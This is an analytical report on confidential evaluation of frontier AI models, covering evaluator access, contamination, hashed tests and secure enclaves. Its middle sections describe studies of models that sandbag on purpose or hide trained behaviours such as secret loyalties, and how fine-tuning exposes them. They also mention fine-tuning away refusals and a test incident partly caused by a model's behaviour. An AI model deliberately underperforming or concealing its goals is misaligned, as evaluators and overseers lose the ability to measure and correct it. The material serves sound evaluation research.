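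### What deeper access adds

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence for deeper access. The researchers used eight published methods to make a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, "unlearn" hazardous biology, producing 65 versions. They then tried to restore the knowledge with eleven techniques, five that changed only the model's input and six that altered its internal states or weights.

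The original model correctly answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice biology questions. The most successful unlearning method reduced this to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best input-based technique raised the score to 28%, while the best technique that altered the model raised it to 66%. An evaluator with black-box access would have concluded that the knowledge was gone, even though almost all of it could be recovered.

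Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best input-based technique on 64 of the 65 versions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's evaluator, contributed private input-based techniques that most of the team couldn't see, and fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60. Fine-tuning took no more than 16 training steps and 128 examples. That seems too little to teach a model much biology from scratch, so most of the knowledge was probably still in the model.

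The experiment was narrow, since every version came from one small model and the questions were multiple-choice. The meaning of the 66% is also debatable, because a fine-tuned score exaggerates what users can get out of the model today if they can only send prompts. Che and colleagues regard this as a safety margin, like building a bridge to carry more than its expected load. The margin seems justified if someone might steal the weights or invent better prompts, but a developer deciding whether to release a model through a well-guarded interface could reasonably want the score without fine-tuning as well.

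Fine-tuning also helps when a model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams from AISI and the research group FAR.AI, among others. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests. The other team spent 160 person-hours trying to identify those two by reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining internal states. It classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three normal models. After another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models, it classified two correctly.

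This is a poor result for detection, and the extra time may partly explain the small improvement. But training worked much better for measuring ability. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so it was unreliable as proof of sandbagging. That matters less to an evaluator of dangerous capabilities, who mainly needs to know what the model can do. The demonstration had to come from the same kind of task, as training on other tasks failed. Taylor and colleagues also caution that models that learned to sandbag for reasons of their own might be harder to correct than the ones in the contest.

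A later comparison is less favourable to white-box access. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess them. They gave an AI investigator different tools and measured how often one of its ten guesses named the right behaviour. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with an ordinary chat interface. The best result, 58.0%, came from a black-box tool in which a second AI model wrote many varied passages for the target to continue. White-box tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier models but did not reliably help on the harder ones. One white-box tool reduced the overall rate to 22.3%.

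The investigator's poor use of its tools partly explains this result. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good clues that the AI investigator ignored or failed to interpret, so a better investigator might reverse the ranking. The top-ranked tool also needed more than a chat window, because it fed the model raw text without the usual conversation format. Developers could allow this without exposing any of the model's internals.

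These experiments had different aims. Che and colleagues tested whether a model still had an ability that someone had tried to remove, and being able to retrain the model helped a great deal. Sheshadri and colleagues were looking for an unknown habit, and a wide variety of prompts helped more than a view of the internals. For dangerous-capability testing, the most valuable step on Charnock and colleagues' scale therefore seems to be from AL1 to AL2, which adds fine-tuning. The case for accepting the security risks of AL3 is weaker at present, and will depend on better tools for reading what is inside a model.

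### Versions without safeguards

Safeguards can fail after release, and someone who steals a model's weights can train the safeguards out of it. Evaluators can measure what the model could do in those cases by testing a version without safeguards. Comparing the results with those from the safeguarded version shows how much of the model's safety comes from its safeguards and how much from its lack of dangerous knowledge.

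Charnock and colleagues include this version at AL1, their lowest level. Their scale mainly measures how much an evaluator can see and change, so it is a poor guide to the danger of misuse. A thief with an evaluator's password could misuse such a version without stealing the weights, until the developer noticed.

Withholding the version of a model without safeguards gives little protection if the developer offers unrestricted fine-tuning. Che and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on as few as ten examples broke its refusals. An evaluator at AL2 could therefore probably remove the safeguards itself, but this would use up part of a short testing period and might produce a worse version than the developer's.

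Removing refusals does not guarantee an accurate measurement. Taylor and colleagues warn that training a model to stop refusing may remove only its open refusals, while it still gives worse answers without saying so. In their experiments, such training did not eliminate sandbagging. Evaluators therefore have reason to want fine-tuning access even when the developer has supplied a version that never refuses.

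Developers now sell something similar to selected customers. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model as Claude Fable 5, for general use, and as Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, for a small number of trusted partners. By September, it was offering the next version, Mythos 5.1, to vetted individuals and organisations, and described that version's safeguards in biology and cybersecurity as "more permissive". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply. A company that vets customers for this kind of access will find it harder to argue that no evaluator could be trusted with it. However, Mythos may still have some safeguards, so testing it could lead evaluators to underestimate what the model can do without any.

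### What evaluators have received

Developers have often given evaluators much less time than the 20 business days in Charnock and colleagues' scale. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, and evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 had about a week. In that time, evaluators can run tests they already have and find obvious problems. But they can rarely design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong, so even with deep access, a clean result after five days is weak evidence that a model is safe.

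Access to the models has been uneven. According to Charnock and colleagues, developers had at various times offered outsiders fine-tuning, word probabilities and some control over sampling, all of which belong to AL2. OpenAI and Anthropic also gave the British and American government evaluators several versions of their safety filters, along with details of the filters' design and known weaknesses. But as of January 2026, no outside evaluator seemed to have tried white-box access on a closed frontier model, and no developer seemed to have disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires.

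Some disclosures carry almost no risk for the developer. When METR evaluated an OpenAI model, OpenAI assured it that the findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. This kind of statement reveals no secrets and could alert an evaluator that it had missed something. However, METR couldn't verify OpenAI's assurance.

In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of the pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, writes that this was the first time Anthropic had excluded AISI from pre-release testing of any of its models. Other outside testing continued that autumn. The November system card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which is the developer's published report on testing the models, includes a METR report on Mythos 5.2's capabilities (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

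AISI had tested Mythos 5 even while Anthropic was restricting that model to selected American organisations. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* does not explain why Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 differently. It reports that Anthropic had acknowledged an incident in August involving AISI's testing, caused partly by failures in security controls and partly by the model's own behaviour. Investigators found no real-world harm, but Anthropic paused some external cybersecurity evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring. Developers have to plan for the model doing damage during a test as well as for evaluators leaking secrets, and a version with fewer safeguards makes such damage more likely.

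Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditors had. For a system card, this would mean stating which version each evaluator tested, with which safeguards, with what depth of access and for how many days. These facts would reveal nothing about the weights or the test questions, so the disclosure paradox doesn't justify omitting them.

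## Tests that evaluators keep secret from developers

Researchers call it contamination when a test's questions get into a model's training data, which means a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. Contamination often happens by accident, when someone posts a test online and a developer collects the page along with much of the rest of the web.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured contamination in four public base models, which have learned to continue text but haven't yet been trained as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one new question from each of 20 well-known tests, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test with the correct answers, none of which were in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, including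 a typo in one of them. It also reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a science quiz. DeepSeek's model reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

When the researchers marked every reproduced question wrong, ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last of the four. The drop may overstate the effect of contamination, because ERNIE could probably have solved some of those questions without having seen them. But the researchers counted only near-exact copies, so they would have missed any questions the model had learned in paraphrased form.

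In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) ran a controlled experiment to measure how leaks affect scores. Singh wrote 2,048 sets of multiple-choice programming tasks in which the right choice depended on an arbitrary fact that no model could work out, and trained two copies of each model, giving each copy the facts for a different half of the tasks. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points from about 25%, the score expected from guessing. The gain was almost as large when Singh reworded the tasks, so an evaluator can't fix a leaked test by rephrasing it.

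When a test measures danger, contamination can make a model look either more or less dangerous. If Wren's questions and answers got into Alder's training data by accident, the model would look more dangerous, and it would also have learned some dangerous facts. If Alder trained the model to fail the questions, the model would look safer. Letting the model keep writing probably wouldn't expose this cheating, because the model would have learned not to give the right answers.

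Secrecy doesn't prevent every kind of contamination. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, identify five ways an answer can reach a model, and keeping the questions private blocks only the first:

- The questions themselves get into the training data.
- The model trains on the sources that the question writers used.
- The model trains on news of an event that the test asks it to predict.
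- The model practises on so many similar questions that it learns the pattern.
- The model finds the answer during the test, for example by searching the web.

Training on the sources is less of a problem for Wren than for someone testing reasoning, because a model that learned about viruses from published papers can still help an attacker. Training on similar questions is a bigger concern. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3, a test made of puzzle games, became public. Anthropic could therefore have trained the model on similar puzzles without seeing the hidden ones, though nobody has shown that it did.

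### Ways of holding a test back

**Private question sets.** ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI tests, publishes some tasks and withholds others in semi-private and private sets. This keeps the withheld tasks off the web, but each test of a commercial model sends the semi-private tasks to an outside company.

ARC Prize also compares scores on the public and semi-private tasks. Developers can train on the public ones, so if the gap between the two narrows over time, the semi-private set may have leaked. The comparison works only if the evaluator knows how hard each set is. On *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, 28 models scored an average of 3.8 points lower on the 30 public questions than on the 112 hidden ones. A difference like that could easily hide a modest gain from training on the public questions.

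A **canary string** is a unique sequence of characters that test makers put in every file containing their questions. Developers can search for it and remove those files before training. If a model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on some text containing it.

BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, introduced the idea in 2022. According to *Reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro have all reproduced the BIG-bench string. This doesn't prove that the models trained on the questions, since blog posts about testing also contain the string. A Google employee replied that the company filters out the text of known test questions instead, which also catches copies without a string. That works for public tests, but Google can't search for Wren's questions unless Wren hands them over.

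Canary strings can also help evaluators detect leaks from a private set. *AgentFairBench* (2026) attaches one to every private question but also publishes the same string online, so a model could have learned it there. A string used only in the private questions would be better evidence of a leak. Even then, a developer that wanted to cheat could delete the string and train on the rest.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, called a hash. Anyone with the file can recompute the hash, but nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to the file, and changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash. Before testing Alder's model, Wren could put its questions, answer key and marking rules in one file, add a long random number so that nobody could use the hash to test guesses about the contents, and publish the hash. If Alder later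 accused Wren of changing the answer key to get a bad result, a reviewer could recompute the hash from Wren's file and compare it with the published one.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) suggests that a published hash also lets outsiders know that two models took the same test. The hash doesn't show that the test is good or stop Alder from recording the questions.

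In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) proposes publishing a test's questions with each answer hashed separately. A developer could then run the test in private, hash its model's answers and see which ones match. The evaluator wouldn't need access to the model, and the published file wouldn't directly reveal any dangerous answers. Several experts would answer each question independently, and the organiser would keep only the questions on which their hashes matched, without reading the answers.

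Bricman's method requires short, exact answers, such as the standard name of a chemical, because an answer that differs by a single letter would count as wrong. The answers must also be hard to guess. To slow down guessing, Bricman suggests a hash that takes one processor core about a minute to compute. Trying 100,000 chemical names would then take about 69 days on one core, but under two hours on 1,000 cores. The delay would deter an amateur but not a government, and a model that could rank the likely answers would shorten the search. Publishing the questions also lets a developer train its model to answer them incorrectly.

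**Rotating questions.** Evaluators can limit how long a leak remains useful by replacing their questions. LiveBench, a general test of language models, draws on recent information, and ARC Prize releases a new version of its test roughly every year. However, rotation makes scores from different years harder to compare. It is also expensive for dangerous subjects, where few people can write good questions and Wren's specialists needed a year to write 200.

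### What the developer's servers can record

Wren's questions have to reach Alder's model as readable text, so Alder can record them whichever of these methods Wren uses. Wren can keep the answer key and marking rules on its own computers. That gives some protection when the answers are hard to work out, but Alder could hire virologists to write its own answer key.

Evaluators usually rely on contracts in which the developer promises not to keep their prompts. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an evaluator has to take this promise on trust. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) adds that the prompts could still be used in later training by mistake. An evaluator could avoid the problem by running the model on its own machines, but the developer would then have to hand over the weights. Special hardware may let an evaluator test the model without seeing its weights or revealing the prompts to the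 developer.

In 2026, evaluators' need to keep tests secret conflicted with monitoring for misuse. Starting on June 9, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required the company to keep all prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, because some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question. ARC Prize then declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

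The policy would have been a particular problem for tests of dangerous knowledge. Anthropic's staff could normally read a stored conversation only if an automated system had flagged it as potentially harmful, and the company could keep flagged conversations for longer than 30 days. Such a system should flag detailed questions about altering viruses. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic had dropped the requirement by early September, after business customers objected. OpenAI had announced in August that it would monitor its frontier models for misuse without retaining prompts. Evaluators still have to trust such assurances unless they can inspect the developer's systems.

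### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI announced in November 2024. OpenAI used it to showcase its o3 model that December, and Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's support for the project at about the same time. But many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that an AI company was paying for the work, and Epoch AI did not explain until January 2025 who could see the problems.

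Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for 50 that Epoch AI was still finishing. OpenAI would receive those problems but not their solutions. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement.

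Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI wrote in a discussion of the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that Epoch and OpenAI had a verbal agreement not to use the material for training. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke it. But a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, for example by using it to choose between versions of a model. Outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI had done this either, and its competitors didn't have the same opportunity.

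The mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, which kept the test secret from almost everyone except OpenAI, one of the companies it was meant to measure. Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish the same information. Withholding the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI was a more substantial safeguard, because it let Epoch AI compare a model's results on those problems with its results on problems whose solutions OpenAI had.

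OpenAI still owned those 50 problems and could read the questions. It also kept its exclusive access after the reforms. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes 338 of the 350 problems in the expanded collection as private but notes that OpenAI has exclusive access to some of the collection. "Private" can therefore mean hidden from the public but not from a developer, so anyone who publishes a score should state whether the developer had access to the problems.

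### A nuclear classifier with secrets on both sides

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, worked together without sharing their most sensitive information. In August 2025, they announced a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into concerning and harmless ones. Much of the NNSA's knowledge of what a dangerous conversation might contain was classified, and Anthropic needed to protect the privacy of the users whose real conversations it had.

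NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of warning signs, classified at a low enough level to share with Anthropic, which used it to build the classifier. To test it, Anthropic generated artificial prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*) from examples the NNSA had supplied. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, and the NNSA checked whether the results matched the correct labels. The two repeated this process to improve the classifier.

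The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. About 73% of the prompts must therefore have been concerning, which leaves only around 80 harmless ones if the total was just over 300. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts would still have had about a 45% chance of flagging none of those 80.

Small error rates matter because dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 conversations about nuclear topics are concerning. A classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce 95 correct warnings and about 1,000 false ones.

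Anthropic did find false alarms when it used the classifier on some of its real traffic. Events in the Middle East led more people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these harmless conversations. A second system, which reviewed flagged conversations in groups, correctly identified them as discussions of the news. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who didn't know it was running.

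This arrangement worked without either side revealing its main secrets, but neither could fully check the other's work. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the NNSA had left important warning signs off the list, and the NNSA couldn't measure how many dangerous conversations the classifier missed in real use. The NNSA also had less reason to hide its material than an examiner would, because it wanted Anthropic to build a detector from the list. Wren's questions, by contrast, become useless if Alder builds anything from them.

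### Contesting a test that the developer can't read

Developers can object that a secret test gives them no way to challenge a bad result, and evaluators can reply that showing the questions would ruin the test. Both are right, but much of what a developer needs to challenge a result is separate from the questions.

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping a test's questions and answers private but publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The makers of the SAT, the American college admission test, keep current questions secret but publish studies of how well scores predict college grades. Wren could similarly publish how virologists and novices scored on its questions. If the virologists did much better, Alder would have some reason to believe that the test measured expertise.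 Truong and colleagues also want test makers to disclose conflicts of interest, since some sell services to the companies they evaluate.

A dispute over ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a developer can contest without seeing a test's hidden questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the official setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI showed in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the model did much better when it could keep its reasoning and summarise earlier steps. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that using the same setup for every company made comparisons fair. ARC Prize now labels results from its standard setup separately from those that use a developer's own memory features. OpenAI could make its case because ARC Prize had published its testing software and some sample tasks.

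Publishing a test's design doesn't establish whether a particular answer is correct. The two sides could appoint a reviewer they both trust to decide that. The reviewer would read the whole test, use the published hash to confirm that it is the original, and rule on disputed questions. ARC Prize has a panel of outside academics, but they review its methods and not individual results. A reviewer for Wren would need to understand virology and have no ties to either side, and would be one more person who could leak the questions. It would be even harder to find a reviewer for a classified test such as the US government's cyber benchmark.

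Wren could also let Alder inspect 20 of the 200 questions, chosen at random after the test. If 20 of the 200 were faulty, the sample would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of them. Wren would have to replace the 20 it revealed, but that seems reasonable when the result could delay a release. Wren could still use the revealed questions to detect cheating, because a later model that failed them but passed the others would look suspicious.

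Some evaluators could release the entire test after using it. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes a sealed exam in which developers submit their models before seeing the questions, all models run under the same conditions, and the organisers publish everything afterwards. Anyone could then check the questions and the marking, though the organisers would need a new exam each time. This format would suit tests of mathematics or programming, but publishing Wren's answer key would give attackers the information the test was designed to keep from them.

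## Secure enclaves that hide the model and the test from each other

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner is not meant to read. If Alder's model answers Wren's questions only inside an enclave, Wren never handles the weights and Alder never sees the questions. Wren therefore doesn't have to take Alder's word that it kept no record of the questions.

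Chip makers designed enclaves for customers who rent computers from a company they don't fully trust. A cloud company can normally read everything on its machines, and it could also run a different program from the one its customer requested and send back false results. According to *Double Blind Evals*, an enclave prevents both unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude.

### How an enclave works

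The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. Two parties can use these features to run a confidential test:

1. One party starts the enclave. The chip creates a fresh encryption key and scrambles everything the enclave keeps in memory.
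2. As the software loads, each layer computes the hash of the next one. The chip signs the full set of hashes, and this signed statement is the attestation.
3. Each party checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects. It also sends a random number that the attestation must contain, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one.
4. Each party sends its files over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
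5. The enclave runs code that both parties have approved and sends the agreed result to the agreed recipients.
6. The enclave shuts down and destroys its keys, which makes any leftover data unreadable.

The party that starts the enclave gets only one special power, which is to turn it off.

A hash is useful only to someone who knows what software produced it. Ideally, the software is open source and every build produces an identical file, so anyone can rebuild it and compare the hashes. The chip's lowest-level software is secret, so users have to trust the manufacturer for that part. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one manufacturer's enclaves, adds that attestation identifies the code but doesn't establish that it is correct. A badly written program can leak secrets from a genuine enclave.

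Two millionaires could use an enclave to find out which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. Both would read a short program that compares two numbers, check that the enclave is running it, and send in their balances. Testing an AI model is harder because the code may be secret too. Alder's code for running the model reveals how the model is built, and Wren's marking code reveals its methods.

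*Double Blind Evals* proposes letting each party black out the sensitive parts of its code. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Wren could be fairly confident that Alder's hidden code wasn't copying the questions, without learning the model's design.

### Wren's test in an enclave

Suppose Alder and Wren rent an enclave from a cloud company that neither controls. Alder provides a fake model that accepts the same inputs as the real one, and Wren uses it to write its testing code. Both sides approve the code and check the attestation. Alder then sends in the version of the real model without safeguards, and Wren sends in its 200 questions and answer key. The program asks the questions, marks the answers and releases only the score, 160 out of 200. When the enclave shuts down, the transcripts are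 lost, including the model's correct answers about viruses.

This helps with all three forms of the paradox. Alder hasn't exposed its weights, Wren hasn't exposed its test, and the attestation can tie the score to the hashes of the model and the test. Wren can therefore show the government that a particular file got a particular score without revealing any answers, though the government still has to decide whether the test is any good.

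A program can mark short answers, but specialists may need to read longer ones, and then the transcripts must leave the enclave and go to Wren. Alder could also load a weaker model than the one it plans to release. Wren could not detect this from the hash alone, because the hash only identifies the file that was loaded.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to catch this substitution. One enclave publishes the test result in a public log, with the hashes of the model and the test. The developer later serves customers from another enclave, which stops if the model's hash doesn't match the one in the log. Each customer can then check that the model answering them is the one the auditor tested.

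This wouldn't work directly for Wren, because the version without safeguards is a different file from the release version. But Schnabl and colleagues also describe an optional step in which an enclave compresses a model and attests that the smaller file came from the larger one. Alder could perhaps use a similar step to prove that it had made one version from the other.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

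OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for working with data its users can't see, ran an early enclave trial in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and AISI. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe it in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* as the first practical test of enclaves on Nvidia's H100 chips for AI evaluation across two organisations. All the material was public. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small model, as a stand-in for its own, and AISI supplied five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, so neither Anthropic nor AISI owned the machine.

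A researcher could see mock versions of the model and data, use them to write code, and submit the code for approval. Each organisation could read the code but not the other's real files. The result went only to the researcher who started the test.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. Participants found that the system showed them too much technical detail, and wanted something like the padlock that a web browser displays for a secure connection. More seriously, the researcher could see the model's full architecture. That didn't matter for GPT-2, but a developer would want to hide a frontier model's architecture.

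Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which run on ordinary processors instead of the graphics chips (GPUs) that run most AI models. They had to compress Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to make it fit. They then gave it 500 prompts from each of three public tests:

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on a knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
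| Enclave, ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Same number of processor cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| GPU, no enclave, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

Running the test in the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as running it on the same processor cores without one. Using an ordinary processor instead of a GPU cost 21.7 times as much and was about a hundredth as fast. If Wren's 200 answers averaged 500 tokens (words or parts of words), the prototype would take about 15 hours to produce them, at a cost of $5.80. A small secret test was therefore already affordable, and the main obstacle was that a frontier model wouldn't fit in the enclave.

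GPUs with built-in enclave support have since removed most of the slowdown. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same workloads on one machine with the protection on and off. With it on, a model with 229 billion parameters ran about 1.5% slower on four B200 chips and about 3% slower on eight. When the software was poorly configured, the loss was 30 to 40%. Training slowed by 10 to 13%, a small slowdown for an evaluator who wants to fine-tune a model inside an enclave. Both researchers work at the company Confidential.ai, and they measured speed without testing whether the protection holds.

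In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that confidential evaluations needed significant efficiency improvements before they would suit frontier models. For a model that fits on one machine, speed no longer seems to be the main difficulty. But the largest models need many machines, and Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the overhead of encrypting the traffic between them.

In 2026, Google DeepMind tried the method on one of its proprietary models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, running on one H100 in Google's cloud. Isaac, Messing and Lum announced the pilot that August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026). AVERI, a non-profit AI evaluation institute, tested the model on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. It used prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons.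 Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. AVERI staff decrypted and judged the model's answers, so in this case the transcripts did leave the enclave.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* calls this the milestone that the 2024 trial did not reach, because both sides now had real secrets. "Frontier-class" is a generous label for a lightweight model from the previous year, but its weights were proprietary and the test prompts were unpublished.

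*Double Blind Evals* discloses several ways in which the pilot departed from the ideal design. Google decided that running Gemini with only open-source components would take too much engineering, so some of the code was neither inspected nor on the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the operating system and get the same hash, because the build needs Google's private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

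Google was therefore the developer, the owner of the machine and the verifier. The enclave's guarantee depends on the machine's owner and the chip maker not working together, but here the owner was also the company with a reason to look at the prompts. The set-up protects well against accidents, such as a stray log file ending up in a training set, but much less well against a developer determined to cheat. The 2024 trial was better in this respect because Microsoft owned the machine.

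Enclaves are also spreading outside AI safety. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes running users' AI requests on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud, with protections designed to work at global scale. Mitchell's *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (2026) reports that medical models can now be tested on hospitals' patient data without exposing the data or the models' code. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the American government's evaluation centre signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March that covers tests in which the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential, including for national security reasons.

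### Attacks by whoever holds the machine

Researchers at Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology have shown that someone with physical access to a machine can defeat its enclave. Their attack, TEE.fail, uses a device placed between the processor and the memory. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that the device can be built from ordinary parts for under $1,000 and worked against recent enclaves from Intel and AMD.

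The researchers also extracted the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can run a model on an unprotected GPU and still produce a valid attestation. Alder and Wren could therefore carry out every check correctly and still send their secrets to a machine that doesn't protect them.

Intel and AMD responded that their products are not meant to stop physical attacks. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that newer enclaves give up resistance to physical attack in return for very low overhead, so customers have to trust the cloud company to guard the hardware.

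The choice of host therefore matters more than descriptions of "cryptographic" protection suggest. Whoever owns the machine could attack the enclave, Alder to read Wren's questions or Wren to steal the weights. A host with no interest in either secret is safer, but a developer that runs its own data centres may not want to send its best model to anyone else's.

Another precaution is to have a known organisation vouch for each machine, so that a valid signature from a machine in unknown hands isn't enough. Stephenson and colleagues recommend adding such a check, called "proof of cloud", and *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes endorsements from organisations as a defence against physical attacks. These measures help against strangers, but not if the organisation vouching for the machine is the attacker.

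### How valuable a secret can an enclave protect?

Stephenson and colleagues use a model of a seller and a buyer to explain why secrets go unsold, and they propose an enclave as the solution. The seller and the buyer each send an AI agent into the enclave. The seller's agent reveals the invention, the buyer's agent judges it, and the two bargain over a price. If they agree, the enclave releases the invention and the payment together; otherwise, it deletes everything.

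The buyer can no longer take the secret for free, so the seller can safely disclose all of it. In the earlier example, the secret is worth 100 with the buyer's investment and 40 without it, which leaves 60 to bargain over. Stephenson and colleagues assume that the two agents split this gain equally, so the seller gets 40 + 30 = 70 and the buyer gets 30.

The result assumes that the enclave is secure. To relax this assumption, Stephenson and colleagues divide the secret among several enclaves run by different companies, so that stealing it would require at least *k* of the companies to collude. The security of this arrangement then depends on when collusion would be profitable.

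Suppose that each colluding company has a chance *p* of detection, independently of the others, and that detecting any one of them exposes the whole group. The group escapes with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, in which case each member gets an equal share of the secret's value, *w*/*k*. Otherwise each pays a penalty *C*. Collusion doesn't pay if

(1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> × *w*/*k* ≤ [1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>] × *C*

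Rearranging gives the most valuable secret that the arrangement can protect:

*w* = *kC*[1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>] / (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

(Stephenson and colleagues reach the same limit, but the inequality they start from uses *p*<sup>*k*</sup>, the chance that every member is detected, and doesn't lead to it.)

With *p* = 0.2, *k* = 3 and *C* = 10, the group escapes 51.2% of the time and the limit is about 28.6. If the seller's secret is worth 100, only 28.6 of it is safe to disclose. The seller would then get about 48.6 and the buyer 8.6, which is still better for both than no deal. An evaluator can't rely on partial disclosure in this way, because nobody can test a fraction of a model.

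If those amounts are in billions of dollars, weights worth $5 billion are well below the limit. But the 20% chance of detecting each company and the $10 billion penalty are both guesses. In their own rough estimate, Stephenson and colleagues use a detection chance of 0.5% and a penalty of $7.5 billion, about what each of five companies would lose if its enclave business collapsed. They get a limit of about $1 billion, but only by assuming that larger conspiracies are disproportionately easy to detect. With independent detection, as in the formula above, the limit is about $340 million. Protecting $5 billion would require a detection chance of about 6.5% per company, 13 times their figure.

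Even $340 million is optimistic for the arrangements people have tried. Companies can store a secret in pieces, but running a model normally requires putting the weights together, as the Gemini pilot did on one machine. With *k* = 1 and the same estimates, the limit falls to about $38 million. Schnabl and colleagues point out that repeating an audit on several kinds of enclave makes the result more trustworthy, but a single broken enclave can then leak the model and the test.

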